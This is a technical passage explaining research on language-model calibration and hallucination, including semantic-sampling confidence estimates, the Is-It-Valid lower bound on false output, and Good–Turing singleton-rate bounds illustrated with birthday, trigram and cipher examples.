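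Supervised fine-tuning minimises log-loss and DPO does not, so the theory predicts this result. But the result comes from a single model lineage, and other properties of the DPO stage, such as its data, could also matter. The preprint's abstract attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning". The later version by Nakkiran and colleagues, for ICLR 2026, refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". The broader wording suits the evidence better, because the one controlled comparison involves DPO, which does not use a reinforcement-learning loop.

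### Step-by-step reasoning

In the table, base models with calibration errors of about 0.02 when they answer at once have errors of 0.20 or more when they reason first, because their confidence is too low. Suppose a model reaches the right number 60% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many wrong numbers. Of 50 responses, about 30 give the right number, and no wrong number appears more than a few times. The most common answer is then right almost every time, but the model's confidence in it, measured as the share of responses that give it, is only about 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always correct but did not have a strong majority.

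Log-loss would fall if the model shifted probability towards chains of reasoning that end in its most common answer. To do so from the first token, the model would have to predict that answer before doing the reasoning that produces it. It can't easily do that on problems where it needs step-by-step reasoning, which blocks this shift.

Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition problems. On the competition problems, the post-trained Qwen3 models had calibration errors of 0.10 to 0.15, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 for the corresponding base models, so post-training does not always increase calibration error. Reasoning can turn underconfidence into overconfidence.

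### A probe of self-prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how well models could predict their own answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a network's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They tested five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from GSM8K, using all three response styles for each model.

For each question, they sampled 50 responses from the base model and extracted the final answers. They then trained the adapted model to output those answers immediately after the question. If the base model had reasoned for several lines before writing "72", the adapted model had to produce "72" without any reasoning. This trained the adapted model to match the base model's distribution of answers, including its mistakes.

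The score is the KL divergence between the spread of the base model's answers and the adapted model's predictions. Equivalently, it is the adapted model's log-loss on the base model's answers minus the entropy of those answers. A score near zero means a small amount of extra training was enough for the model to predict its own spread. The test used 2,000 questions that were not in the adapter's training data.

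Models with low scores had low calibration errors. Scores were high for the reasoning runs and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences, and calibration was also poor in these cases. Model size had no effect except in the smallest model, which was badly calibrated even though it answered directly. It also failed to predict its own answers.

Still, the plot has only 15 points, all from one family of models and one question set. Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between reasoning and answering directly, which differ in more than predictability. A stronger test would vary predictability while keeping the style of response the same.

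### The estimate from 50 samples

Sampling introduces an error of its own. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that the largest group's share is too high on average if the same samples are used to choose the group and measure its size. This is a form of the winner's curse, because the largest group is probably overrepresented by chance. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.50, the paper's approximation gives an average estimate of about 0.56 from 50 samples.

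The effect can be larger in relative terms for an arbitrary fact. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over 365 birthdays. Among 50 samples, there is a 97% chance that at least two are the same date. The most common date therefore usually has a share of 0.04 or more, although the model's probability for it is about 0.003, so a perfectly calibrated model would look slightly overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues use the same 50 samples to pick the most common answer and to measure its share. The calibration errors they report for base models are so small that this bias could account for part of them. Wang and colleagues propose picking the most common answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. This gives an unbiased estimate of the model's probability for the chosen answer, but the estimate tends to fall below the probability of the model's most likely answer,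 because the most common answer in the first batch is sometimes only the model's second most likely.

With 50 samples in the first batch, the new estimate is less biased only when the top two answers are within about nine percentage points of each other. At somewhat larger margins, it can give a lower ECE while being further from the true share. A lower estimate makes an overconfident model look better calibrated, so a drop in ECE alone does not prove that the measurement has improved.

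Wang and colleagues tested both methods on commercial models from five families (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral) with three sets of open questions, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. In most cases, the two-batch confidence had a lower calibration error than the confidence the models stated in words. This supports sampling as a way to measure the confidence of a post-trained model. The experiment does not test the claim about base models, and the two-batch confidence could have a lower error than stated confidence without being well calibrated.

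### Grouping, temperature and wording

The estimate also depends on how the responses are sorted into groups. If the grouping model wrongly splits 31 equivalent responses into groups of 20 and 11, the confidence falls from 0.62 to 0.40. If it merges different answers, the confidence rises. The grouping model in these experiments belongs to one of the families being tested, but it only compares answers and does not judge whether they are true.

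A collapsing function must either group two answers or separate them, even when they agree only in part, as "1912" and "April 1912" do. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) object to discrete groups for this reason in *Mapping from Meaning*. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and measure how widely the points spread. This preserves partial similarity, but the spread is not a probability, so we can't check whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

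Semantic confidence also depends on temperature. As temperature approaches zero, a model gives almost the same response every time, so its semantic confidence approaches 1 whatever its accuracy. The finding about base models therefore applies to sampling at temperature 1. In *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, Lamb and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting temperature appropriately improves semantic calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a more thorough intervention, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the spread of answers itself by rewarding responses according to both their correctness and their agreement with other samples.

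A model's confidence can also change with the wording of the question. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" have the same answer, but a model may assign different probabilities to the possible answers depending on which one it is given. This can happen even if the model is calibrated, because calibration is an average over many questions and doesn't require the probabilities for two wordings of one question to match. Measuring the model's confidence about the fact, rather than about one sentence, therefore requires varying the wording.

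Cox and colleagues compared six responses to one wording of a question with one response to each of six paraphrases, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They report that the paraphrases gave better calibration, but they use "calibration" to mean how well the uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. They measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. This measure depends only on how the answers are ranked, so it would not change if every confidence were too high by the same amount.

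### Agreement on a falsehood

Repeated sampling measures how consistent a model's answers are. Wang and colleagues note that a model can have a confidence of 1 and be wrong on every sample. In a calibrated model, consistency matches accuracy only on average, and only for questions whose correct answers follow the same pattern as the training text.

Nakkiran and colleagues would expect the link to fail on TruthfulQA, for example, which is a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most people who write about a subject repeat a myth, log-loss is lower for a model that repeats it too. Fifty out of fifty responses may then agree on the myth, and the model's probabilities would accurately describe what people write.

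The exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a base model is miscalibrated on a new question set, a defender of the theory can always say that the set differed too much from the pretraining text. The prediction is testable only if someone decides beforehand which sets are similar enough to that text. Four question sets are a narrow basis for that judgement, and the five worked examples in each prompt probably made the prompts more like the pretraining text than the questions alone would have been.

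Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why one model can be calibrated on several sets of questions at once. It requires the network to identify which set a question belongs to, so that it can apply a different correction to each. That is easy when the sets are trivia and word problems. A mixture of questions about well-documented and obscure facts, all phrased in the same way, would be a harder test.

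Sampling also takes a lot of computation. It needs 50 responses per question instead of one, which rules it out for many everyday uses. Testing one model with one style of response on 10,000 questions takes half a million responses, before any grouping.

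## How classification error bounds the rate of false output

A base model will repeat myths that are common in its training text, so Kalai and colleagues ask how often a model would generate falsehoods if its training text contained none. They compare generation with a yes/no task, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier decides whether a text is valid or an error. For a calibrated model, the rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate on this task, as long as errors far outnumber valid texts.

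The proof is a reduction, a standard way of showing that one problem is at least as hard as another. Any language model gives every text a probability, so we can use it as a classifier by calling the more probable texts valid. If that classifier makes many mistakes and the model is calibrated, the model must also generate many errors.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. In the examples that Kalai and colleagues give, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" are valid. "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error, and so is the greeting "Greatings. How kan eye help?" The training distribution p produces only valid texts, and the error rate of a model p̂ is the probability that a text it generates is an error:

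err = p̂(E)

The classifier's test is half valid texts and half errors. For each item, toss a coin. On heads, draw a text from the training distribution; the right label is "valid". On tails, pick one of the errors, all equally likely; the right label is "error". If |E| is the number of errors, the probability that the test presents a text x is

D(x) = p(x)/2 if x is valid, and D(x) = 1/(2|E|) if x is an error

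The classifier labels x "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and "error" otherwise. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a text drawn from D. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the calibration gap at the threshold 1/|E|. Log-loss training tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities could lower the loss. Suppose the classifier mislabels 30% of the test items, there are 100 errors for every valid text, and δ is 0.02. The model's error rate is then at least 2(0.30) − 1/100 − 0.02 = 0.57, or 57%.

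The inequality holds for every model, calibrated or not. A large δ simply makes it weak.

### The proof

Let A be the set of texts with probability above 1/|E|, and B the set of the rest. The classifier accepts everything in A and rejects everything in B, so its mistakes are the errors in A and the valid texts in B.

Take the errors in A first. The test presents each of them with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates each with a probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Adding them up gives

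p̂(errors in A) ≥ 2 × D(errors in A)

This step doesn't use calibration.

In B, the mistakes are valid texts that the model considers improbable. Half of the test comes from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, so 2 × D(valid texts in B) equals p(B). The model's own probability of generating something in B is at least p(B) − δ, because p̂ and p differ by the same amount on B as on A. Part of that probability may belong to valid texts, but B contains at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must be errors:

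p̂(errors in B) ≥ 2 × D(valid texts in B) − |V|/|E| − δ

The sum of the two inequalities is the theorem.

The factor 2 comes from the coin toss. Suppose the classifier rejects a share r of the training texts and accepts a share a of the random errors. Each share counts for half of the test, so err_iiv = (r + a)/2, and the theorem becomes

err ≥ r + a − |V|/|E| − δ

No constant larger than 2 would work in general. If valid texts and errors are indistinguishable, the classifier is wrong about half the time, and twice that is about 100%, the highest error rate a model can have.

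The proof does not depend on tokens or on the order in which a model writes, so the same inequality would apply to a program that composed whole sentences at once, if it fitted the same distribution equally well. Hallucinations therefore arise not only because a model writes an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then has to produce a date. The theorem also holds if gibberish, which makes up most strings of characters, is put in a third set that never appears in the test and counts towards err whenever the model generates it.

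### Questions and answers

For a model that answers questions, let c be a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution and r a response. The test now presents either a prompt with its training answer or a prompt with a randomly chosen wrong answer. Let K be the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt and k the largest number of valid ones. The classifier accepts a response if p̂(r | c) is greater than 1/K, and the bound becomes

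err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − k/K − δ

with δ measured at the threshold 1/K. The proof is the same apart from an average over prompts.

Taking the smallest and largest numbers over all prompts keeps the formula simple, but a single yes/no question makes K equal to 1. Then k/K is at least 1, and the bound is vacuous for the whole set. We can avoid this by applying the theorem to one type of question at a time, since it holds for any distribution of prompts. But then δ has to be small for that type of question, not just over the training text as a whole.

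### One unseen birthday

Suppose the prompt asks for the birthday of a person whose date of birth never appears in the training data. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and "I don't know" is also valid, so K is 364 and k is 2. Suppose that responses to such questions in the training distribution give the date 60% of the time and abstain 40% of the time. The model has learned these rates from questions about other people, but it has no information about this date.

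The calibrated model abstains with probability 0.40 and gives each date 0.60/365, or about 0.0016. The threshold is 1/364, about 0.0027, so the classifier accepts the abstention and rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, which makes up 60% of the training half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.30. Since the model and the training distribution both abstain 40% of the time, δ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is 0.600 − 0.005, or 59.5%, and the model's error rate is 0.60 × 364/365, or 59.8%.

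The table compares this model with two others, averaged over many people whose birthdays the model has never seen. One abstains 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates. The other abstains 40% of the time and names 3 July the rest of the time.

| Model | Error rate | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | Log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 59.8% | 0.600 | 0 | 59.5% | 4.21 |
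| Abstains 99% of the time | 1.0% | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.5% | 6.31 |
| Names 3 July or abstains | 59.8% | 0.601 | 0.598 | none (below zero) | infinite |

The second model has no more information about birthdays than the first and is no better as a classifier, but it is wrong only 1% of the time. It avoids the bound by abstaining far more often than abstentions occur in the training text, which raises its log-loss by 2.09 nats per question. Pretraining therefore pushes it back towards answering 60% of the time.

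The third model errs as often as the calibrated one, but the theorem gives no bound for it. A model with a large δ may be far too cautious or far too confident, and the inequality does not distinguish between the two. Such a model can therefore have a low error rate, but does not necessarily have one.

A cleverer choice of threshold would not help. Suppose a classifier accepts abstentions and any m of the 365 dates. It has no information about which date is right, so on average it rejects the right one with probability 1 − m/365 and accepts a share m/365 of the wrong ones. Twice its misclassification rate is

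0.60 × (1 − m/365) + m/365

which is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 0.60.

The 60% comes from how often the training text gives an answer. If it always gave one, the calibrated model would almost always be wrong, and if it gave one a tenth of the time, the model would be wrong about 10% of the time. Adding abstentions to the training data therefore reduces errors. But a calibrated model abstains only as often as its training text does, which may have little to do with how much the model itself has learned, because people rarely write anything about a birthday they don't know.

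### Forced choices and the trigram example

The bound is useless for a question with two options, one right and one wrong, because k/K is then 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions where exactly one response is valid and abstaining isn't allowed. If every question has at least C options, some threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a classifier for which

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × err_iiv

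This formula has no δ. The proof uses a threshold chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the chance of accepting a response equals the probability the model gives it. The classifier then rejects the right answer with an average probability of err, the total probability the model gives to wrong answers. It accepts a randomly chosen wrong answer with an average probability of at most err/(C − 1), because at least C − 1 wrong answers share that total. The average misclassification rate is half the sum of these two probabilities, so it is at most (err/2) × C/(C − 1). At least one threshold has a misclassification rate no higher than this average, and rearranging gives the theorem.

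The paper illustrates it with two sentences and a trigram model:

- "She lost it and was completely out of…" should continue with "her mind".
- "He lost it and was completely out of…" should continue with "his mind".

The model predicts the next word from only the previous two, "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences. Any classifier based on that probability accepts "her mind" in both or rejects it in both, so it is wrong in one of them. The same goes for "his mind", so err_iiv is 1/2 at every threshold. With C = 2, the error rate is at least 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 50%. Calculating the error rate directly also gives 50%. If the model writes "her mind" with probability h, it is wrong with probability 1 − h after "She" and h after "He", which averages to 1/2 for any h.

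More training text wouldn't help, because the trigram model cannot represent the rule. More generally, replacing err_iiv with the lowest misclassification rate that any model in a family can reach, with any settings and any threshold, gives a lower bound on the errors of every model in that family. When abstention is possible, the usual k/K and δ are subtracted from the bound.

Modern models fail in a similar way when they count letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which makes a simple pattern hard to represent. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the error comes from the model rather than the data, assuming that V3 and R1 were trained on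 similar text.

Because the multiple-choice theorem has no calibration term, it applies to post-trained models too. Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday, but the model can't give that answer on an exam that accepts only A, B, C or D. If all four choices are equally plausible, it will be wrong 75% of the time on average.

### Questions too hard to compute

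A classifier can also fail when the answer is fully determined but takes too long to work out. Kalai and colleagues take the prompt "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a message encrypted with a secret key. In a secure system, no efficient program without the key can tell the real message from a random one much better than by tossing a coin. Say that a classifier breaks the system to degree β if it is wrong at most (1 − β)/2 of the time. If a model's thresholded probabilities don't achieve this, its answers are wrong with a probability of at least

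1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ

where M is the number of possible messages. With a million messages and β = 0.02, the error rate is at least 98%, minus δ. The training text may contain only correct decryptions, and the model may give each possible message the same probability, which makes δ zero. Calibration is easy here, and the right answer is out of reach.

This example involves a different kind of ignorance from the birthday example, because a long enough search would find the key, but no amount of computation would reveal an unrecorded date of birth.

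### How far the bound reaches

The inequality gives only a lower bound on false output, so a calibrated model can be wrong often even when its classifier is accurate. Suppose a question about who wrote a certain poem has a million plausible wrong answers. The model gives the right poet a probability of 0.50 and ten better-known poets 0.05 each. With a threshold of one in a million, the classifier accepts the right name and rejects all but ten of the wrong ones, so its misclassification rate is 0.0005%. If the training text always names the right poet, δ is zero, because the set of accepted answers, A, has a probability of 1 under both distributions. The lower bound is then about 0.001%, although the model is wrong half the time.

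The gap arises because the test samples errors evenly, and most of the million wrong names are implausible. The model's own errors are concentrated on the ten plausible ones. A test built from such plausible errors would be much harder, but the proof would no longer work, because it relies on every error having the same small probability in the test.

The classifier is the model's own probability with a threshold, so a high err_iiv does not mean that no other method could recognise the falsehoods. P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer, may separate right answers from wrong ones better than the probability of the answer itself. A developer could use it to replace doubtful answers with abstentions. The combined system would abstain more often than the training text does, so it would have a larger δ and the theorem would permit a lower error rate. Some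 filter of this kind could pick out the right answer unless every possible classifier fails, as with the unseen birthday. In that case, the system can reliably avoid an error only by abstaining.

Nobody can calculate the bound for most open questions, because the threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false answers. That number is 364 for a birthday in a fixed format, but it has no obvious value for "Why did the company fail?" Another problem is that V may not be small relative to E when a task has many valid answers. Longer answers also need a definition of error. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. By that standard, a biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has a 64% chance of counting as an error. They acknowledge that measuring the degree of error would be more natural.

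The result is more striking because it assumes error-free training text, which rules out the simplest explanation of false output, that the model copied it. The proof uses this assumption when it equates p(B) with the probability of the valid texts in B. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher with real training text, which contains many falsehoods. This is very plausible for misconceptions that a model copies, but they don't treat it formally.

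The theorem assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the prompts in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. Unusual questions can cause mistakes, and they give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. But users will see a lower error rate than the one the theorem describes if they ask mostly about celebrities while the training text is full of obscure people.

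The 2026 LessWrong post *paper close reading why language models hallucinate* makes a more general complaint. Its author had read only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, and worried that the reduction would be "the trivial one", which turns the model into a classifier by setting a threshold on its probabilities, then relates the classifier's mistakes to the model's. The reduction does work this way, and its proof takes less than a page. A short proof is not a defect in itself. The complaint applies more to the explanation than to the theorem, because the reduction replaces the question of why the model generates falsehoods with the question of why its probabilities can't separate them from truths, and the second question still needs an answer. The unseen birthday, the trigram model and the cipher each provide one, using separate arguments.

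The post also suggests that the paper may confuse different classifiers, such as the language model and the reward model that grades its answers during post-training. This concern doesn't apply to this theorem because it uses only the language model's own probabilities. The post's own explanation is that text about a random person's birthday usually continues with a date and hardly ever with "I don't know". This pattern plays a similar role to the 60% in the birthday calculation.

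### Is hallucination inevitable?

Almost any language model is certain to hallucinate in a weak sense. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model that gives every string a positive probability will hallucinate with positive probability, though perhaps only once in a billion years. The claim that hallucination is inevitable becomes interesting when it concerns how often models hallucinate, or when it shows that no model of some useful kind can avoid it.

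*Innovation* (2026) treats these questions separately for Kalai and Vempala's original theorem, strengthening the result about when hallucination must occur at all and adding new lower bounds on its rate. Under the original theorem, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to the probability that the next fact from the source is missing from the training data, up to an error term. In the theorem's basic form, this error term grows with the size of the training corpus, so for a large enough corpus the bound no longer rules out a hallucination rate of zero. Kalai and Vempala avoid the dependence on corpus size with an extra assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are. The later reduction to Is-It-Valid does not have this dependence, because |V|/|E| does not involve the size of the corpus.

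Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and calculate 3 + 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, it must have a large δ on any set of prompts where classification is hard and valid answers are few.

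The "only" in that heading is better supported than the "inevitable", because the theorem does not assume that base models are calibrated, and some models without post-training avoid errors altogether. One example is a model that only repeats its training documents at random. If 30% of new documents from the same source are ones it has never seen, it puts all its probability on a set that has a probability of only 0.70 under p, so δ is 0.30. Its log-loss on new text is infinite, so it is a poor language model. More accurately, errors are unavoidable for models with a small δ, wherever their probabilities fail to separate valid responses from a much larger number of errors. Whether a given base model has a small δ has to be measured.

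Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue for the opposite conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the correct output for every input, and they show that no computable model can learn all such functions. Any model used as a general problem solver will therefore hallucinate on some inputs. The database program does not refute this, because their definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. Kalai and colleagues count that response as valid. The two results are compatible, and much of the apparent dispute comes from this difference. The definition used by Kalai and colleagues seems more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, since an admission of ignorance does not mislead them.

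Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas prove a trade-off between validity and breadth in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). In this setting, a learner sees examples from an unknown language, meaning a set of valid strings, and has to generate more strings from it. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid strings or misses some valid ones. Missing valid strings is a form of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow selection of the possible outputs. Calibration plays a related role in the Is-It-Valid bound. It prevents a model from producing only a few safe outputs, because the texts to which the model assigns low probability must have roughly the same total probability under the model as in the training distribution.

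The database program is reliable because it abstains on almost everything, which also makes it useless for tasks such as drafting a letter. It proves that a system can avoid falsehoods, but leaves open how much such a system could do. A practical assistant falls somewhere between this program and a base model, and neither theorem determines the best point between them.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues wrote that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them. The journal version, published in April 2026, keeps the inequality and its proof but restricts this claim to calibrated models. The restriction is needed because a program that always says "I don't know" generates valid outputs without being able to classify anything. Kalai and colleagues add that aligned models, meaning those trained to behave as users want, "should not hallucinate and hence should be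 poorly calibrated".

In that sentence, "poorly calibrated" refers to δ, which compares the model's outputs with the pretraining distribution. Suppose a model gives Einstein's birthday with full confidence and always abstains on birthdays it has never seen. Its δ on the unseen birthdays is 0.60, because only 40% of the responses in the training text are abstentions. But every date it gives with full confidence is right, so its expected calibration error is zero on the questions it answers. To avoid hallucinations, a model must differ from the training text in when it answers, but its confidence in its answers can still be accurate.

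Some post-trained models do behave this way on the birthday question. In the LessWrong post's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both responded to the paper's prompt by saying they did not know Kalai's birthday. The default DeepSeek chat model gave a wrong date three times in a row, and it still made one up with its reasoning mode switched on. When the prompt explicitly gave it the option to say it didn't know, it abstained in both modes. These are only a few queries about one man's birthday, but they show that a model can give false dates under one prompt and abstain under another.

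## Facts seen once in training and the error rate they imply

When a calibrated model is asked for birthdays it has never seen, it gives false dates about as often as its training text gives true ones. The error rate for birthdays in general also depends on how often questions are about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. We can't count these missing birthdays directly, but we can estimate them from the facts that appear exactly once in the text.

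### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose ten newspaper notices each give one person's birthday. Four are about Ana, three about Ben, and one each about Carl, Dina and Eva. The missing mass is the probability that the next notice from the same source will be about someone new. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of people who appear exactly once divided by the number of notices, which here is 3/10. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

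We can see why it works by setting one notice aside and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do if the notice is about Ana or Ben, but not if it is about Carl, Dina or Eva. So three of the ten notices are about someone who doesn't appear in the other nine.

If a fact has probability q in each of N independent draws, it appears exactly once with probability Nq(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹. On average it adds q(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹ to the estimate and q(1 − q)ᴺ to the missing mass. The difference is q²(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹, and over all facts these differences add up to at most 1/N for any distribution.

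A single sample can still be unlucky. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee from earlier work in statistics: with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the missing mass. For γ = 0.01, this margin is about 0.06 with 10,000 examples and 0.0006 with 100 million. For ten notices it is greater than 1, so the guarantee is worthless.

### The bound of 2024

Kalai and Vempala applied the estimate to language models that generate text without a prompt. In their setting, each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary piece of information that may be true or false, and the training documents contain only true ones. Let MF be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents N. Their simplest bound is

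err ≥ MF − Mis − (3/γ) × |F|/|H| − √(6 ln(6/γ)/N)

where |F| is the number of true factoids, |H| is the number of false ones, and Mis measures miscalibration. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ, so γ is the chance that an unlucky draw of the facts or the documents breaks it. (The paper uses δ for this probability.)

The source of the training text gives unseen factoids a total probability called the missing mass, which is roughly MF. A calibrated model gives them about the same total. Nearly all unseen factoids are false, and the model has no information about which ones are true, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

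To calculate Mis, sort the factoids into bins by the probability the model gives them, so that each bin accounts for about the same share of the model's output. Then replace the source's probabilities within each bin by their average, and compare them with the model's probabilities g:

Mis = ½ × Σ |p(B)/|B| − g(y)|, summed over all factoids y, with B the bin that contains y

For example, suppose a model spreads a probability of 0.70 evenly over the facts it has seen and 0.30 evenly over the rest, while the source assigns these two groups 0.80 and 0.20. With the two groups as bins, Mis is 0.10.

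Mis is a stricter measure than δ, the calibration gap at a single threshold. If the threshold lies on the edge of a bin, δ can't be larger than Mis, but errors in other bins can make Mis large while δ is zero. The argument that log-loss training removes δ would have to hold in every bin at once to imply that Mis is small. Kalai and Vempala also acknowledge that measuring Mis may be computationally intractable for many models, because there are exponentially many ways to word a fact.

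### How many falsehoods, and how alike?

The third term of the bound is small only if falsehoods far outnumber facts. If a fact states what one person ate on one day and where, and there are 1,000 possible dishes and 1,000 possible places, then one combination in a million is true. With γ = 0.01, the term is about 300/1,000,000, or 0.0003. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, it is 300/364, or 0.82. The 2024 bound therefore gives almost no information about birthdays, however many of them appear only once. The large factor in this term comes from Markov's inequality, which divides by γ to turn a statement about an average into one that holds with high probability.

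Kalai and Vempala also assume regularity, which means that, given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in the source. This assumption is too strict even for facts about what people had for lunch. If the training text includes the fact that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant on Tuesday, every other lunch for her that day is ruled out, but no lunches are ruled out for people the text doesn't mention.

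A relaxed version allows an unseen factoid to be up to r times as likely as the average one, and multiplies the third term by r. If the text covers half of all lunches, r is about 2, which weakens the bound only slightly. But if some people eat the same lunch every day, their unseen lunches are easy to guess and r becomes very large. The bound is then very weak, as it should be, because a model could learn these habits and make fewer errors.

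The bound cannot be much higher without further assumptions. The paper describes an algorithm that memorises the training facts, then spreads a total probability of MF evenly over all unseen factoids and the remaining 1 − MF evenly over the facts it has seen. Its error rate is at most MF, and with probability at least 1 − γ its miscalibration is at most 3√(ln(4/γ)/N). The algorithm would be a poor language model, since it mentions Einstein's birthday no more often than Carl's.

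### Adding prompts and abstention

The 2025 theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers questions and allows the answer "I don't know". Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed set of candidates, independently of all other prompts. In the training text, the response to a prompt is the correct answer with probability α, which can differ between prompts, and "I don't know" otherwise.

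A singleton is a prompt that the training data answer exactly once. Abstentions don't count, so a prompt with one answer and three replies of "I don't know" is still a singleton. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples, including abstentions. With probability at least 99%, any learning algorithm produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

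where K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. For birthdays, 2/K is 2/364, or 0.005, in place of the 0.82 from the earlier bound.

The proof starts from the reduction to the Is-It-Valid problem, in which the error rate is at least twice the misclassification rate, apart from small terms and δ. The rest of the proof shows that every classifier is wrong about half the time on prompts whose answers never appear in the training data.

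The key step is to change the order of events. Training uses no information about the right answer to an unanswered prompt, so we can pretend that nature picks this answer only after training has finished. By then the classifier has already accepted some of the 365 dates and rejected the others. Consider any one of them:

- If the classifier accepted the date, this is a mistake unless the date turns out to be right. The probability of a mistake is 364/365, and the date then makes up 1/364 of the wrong answers in the test.
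- If the classifier rejected the date, this is a mistake only if the date turns out to be right. The probability is 1/365, but the date then makes up all the right answers in the test.

Right and wrong answers each make up half of the test, so each date adds ½ × 1/365 to the expected misclassification rate whether the classifier accepts or rejects it. The 365 dates together add ½ whichever ones it accepts, so no architecture, training method or amount of computation can change the total.

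The classifier might do well on one prompt by luck, but the luck averages out over many prompts as long as no single unanswered prompt is very common. A very common prompt is unlikely to go unanswered in a large sample. With 100 million examples, there is a better than 99% chance that the training data contain the answer to every prompt whose answer has a probability above about one in four million.

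### The bounds in numbers

The theorem comes with an upper bound too. An efficient algorithm exists that has δ = 0 and, with probability at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(L + 1) + 13/√N

where L is the largest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. If a prompt has no answer there, it abstains as often as the source would and otherwise picks a candidate at random. Its errors all come from these random picks, so its error rate is the missing mass, less the few picks that happen to be right. The algorithm must know how often the source abstains on each prompt, including prompts it has never seen. A real model would have to estimate this from similar questions.

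For birthdays, with K = L = 364 and a singleton rate of 0.20, the two bounds are:

| Training examples N | Lower bound on the error rate | Upper bound for the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (below zero) | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.08 − δ | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 − δ | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.19 − δ | 0.20 |

The lower bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. Calibrated models trained on 10,000 examples may still make errors, since the missing mass is probably still close to 0.20. The bound doesn't show this because the proof uses generous constants, which make the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N equal to 0.90 at this size. With 100 million examples the term is 0.015, and the bounds are nearly equal.

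### What the singleton rate counts

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose a million examples give birthdays. Of these, 800,000 are about 10,000 celebrities, who appear 80 times each, and the other 200,000 are about people who appear once each. The singleton rate is 0.20, although 95% of the people appear only once.

Kalai and colleagues blur this difference in their introduction by writing that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem doesn't support this if "20% of birthday facts" means a fifth of the people. If a fifth of the people appear once and the rest appear ten times each, the singleton rate is 0.2/8.2, or about 2.4%.

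The memorising algorithm gets all the singletons right. Its errors are on people whose birthdays never appear in the training data, and the singletons only indicate how often such people come up. A real network may well fail to memorise a fact it has seen once, but that would be an additional source of error.

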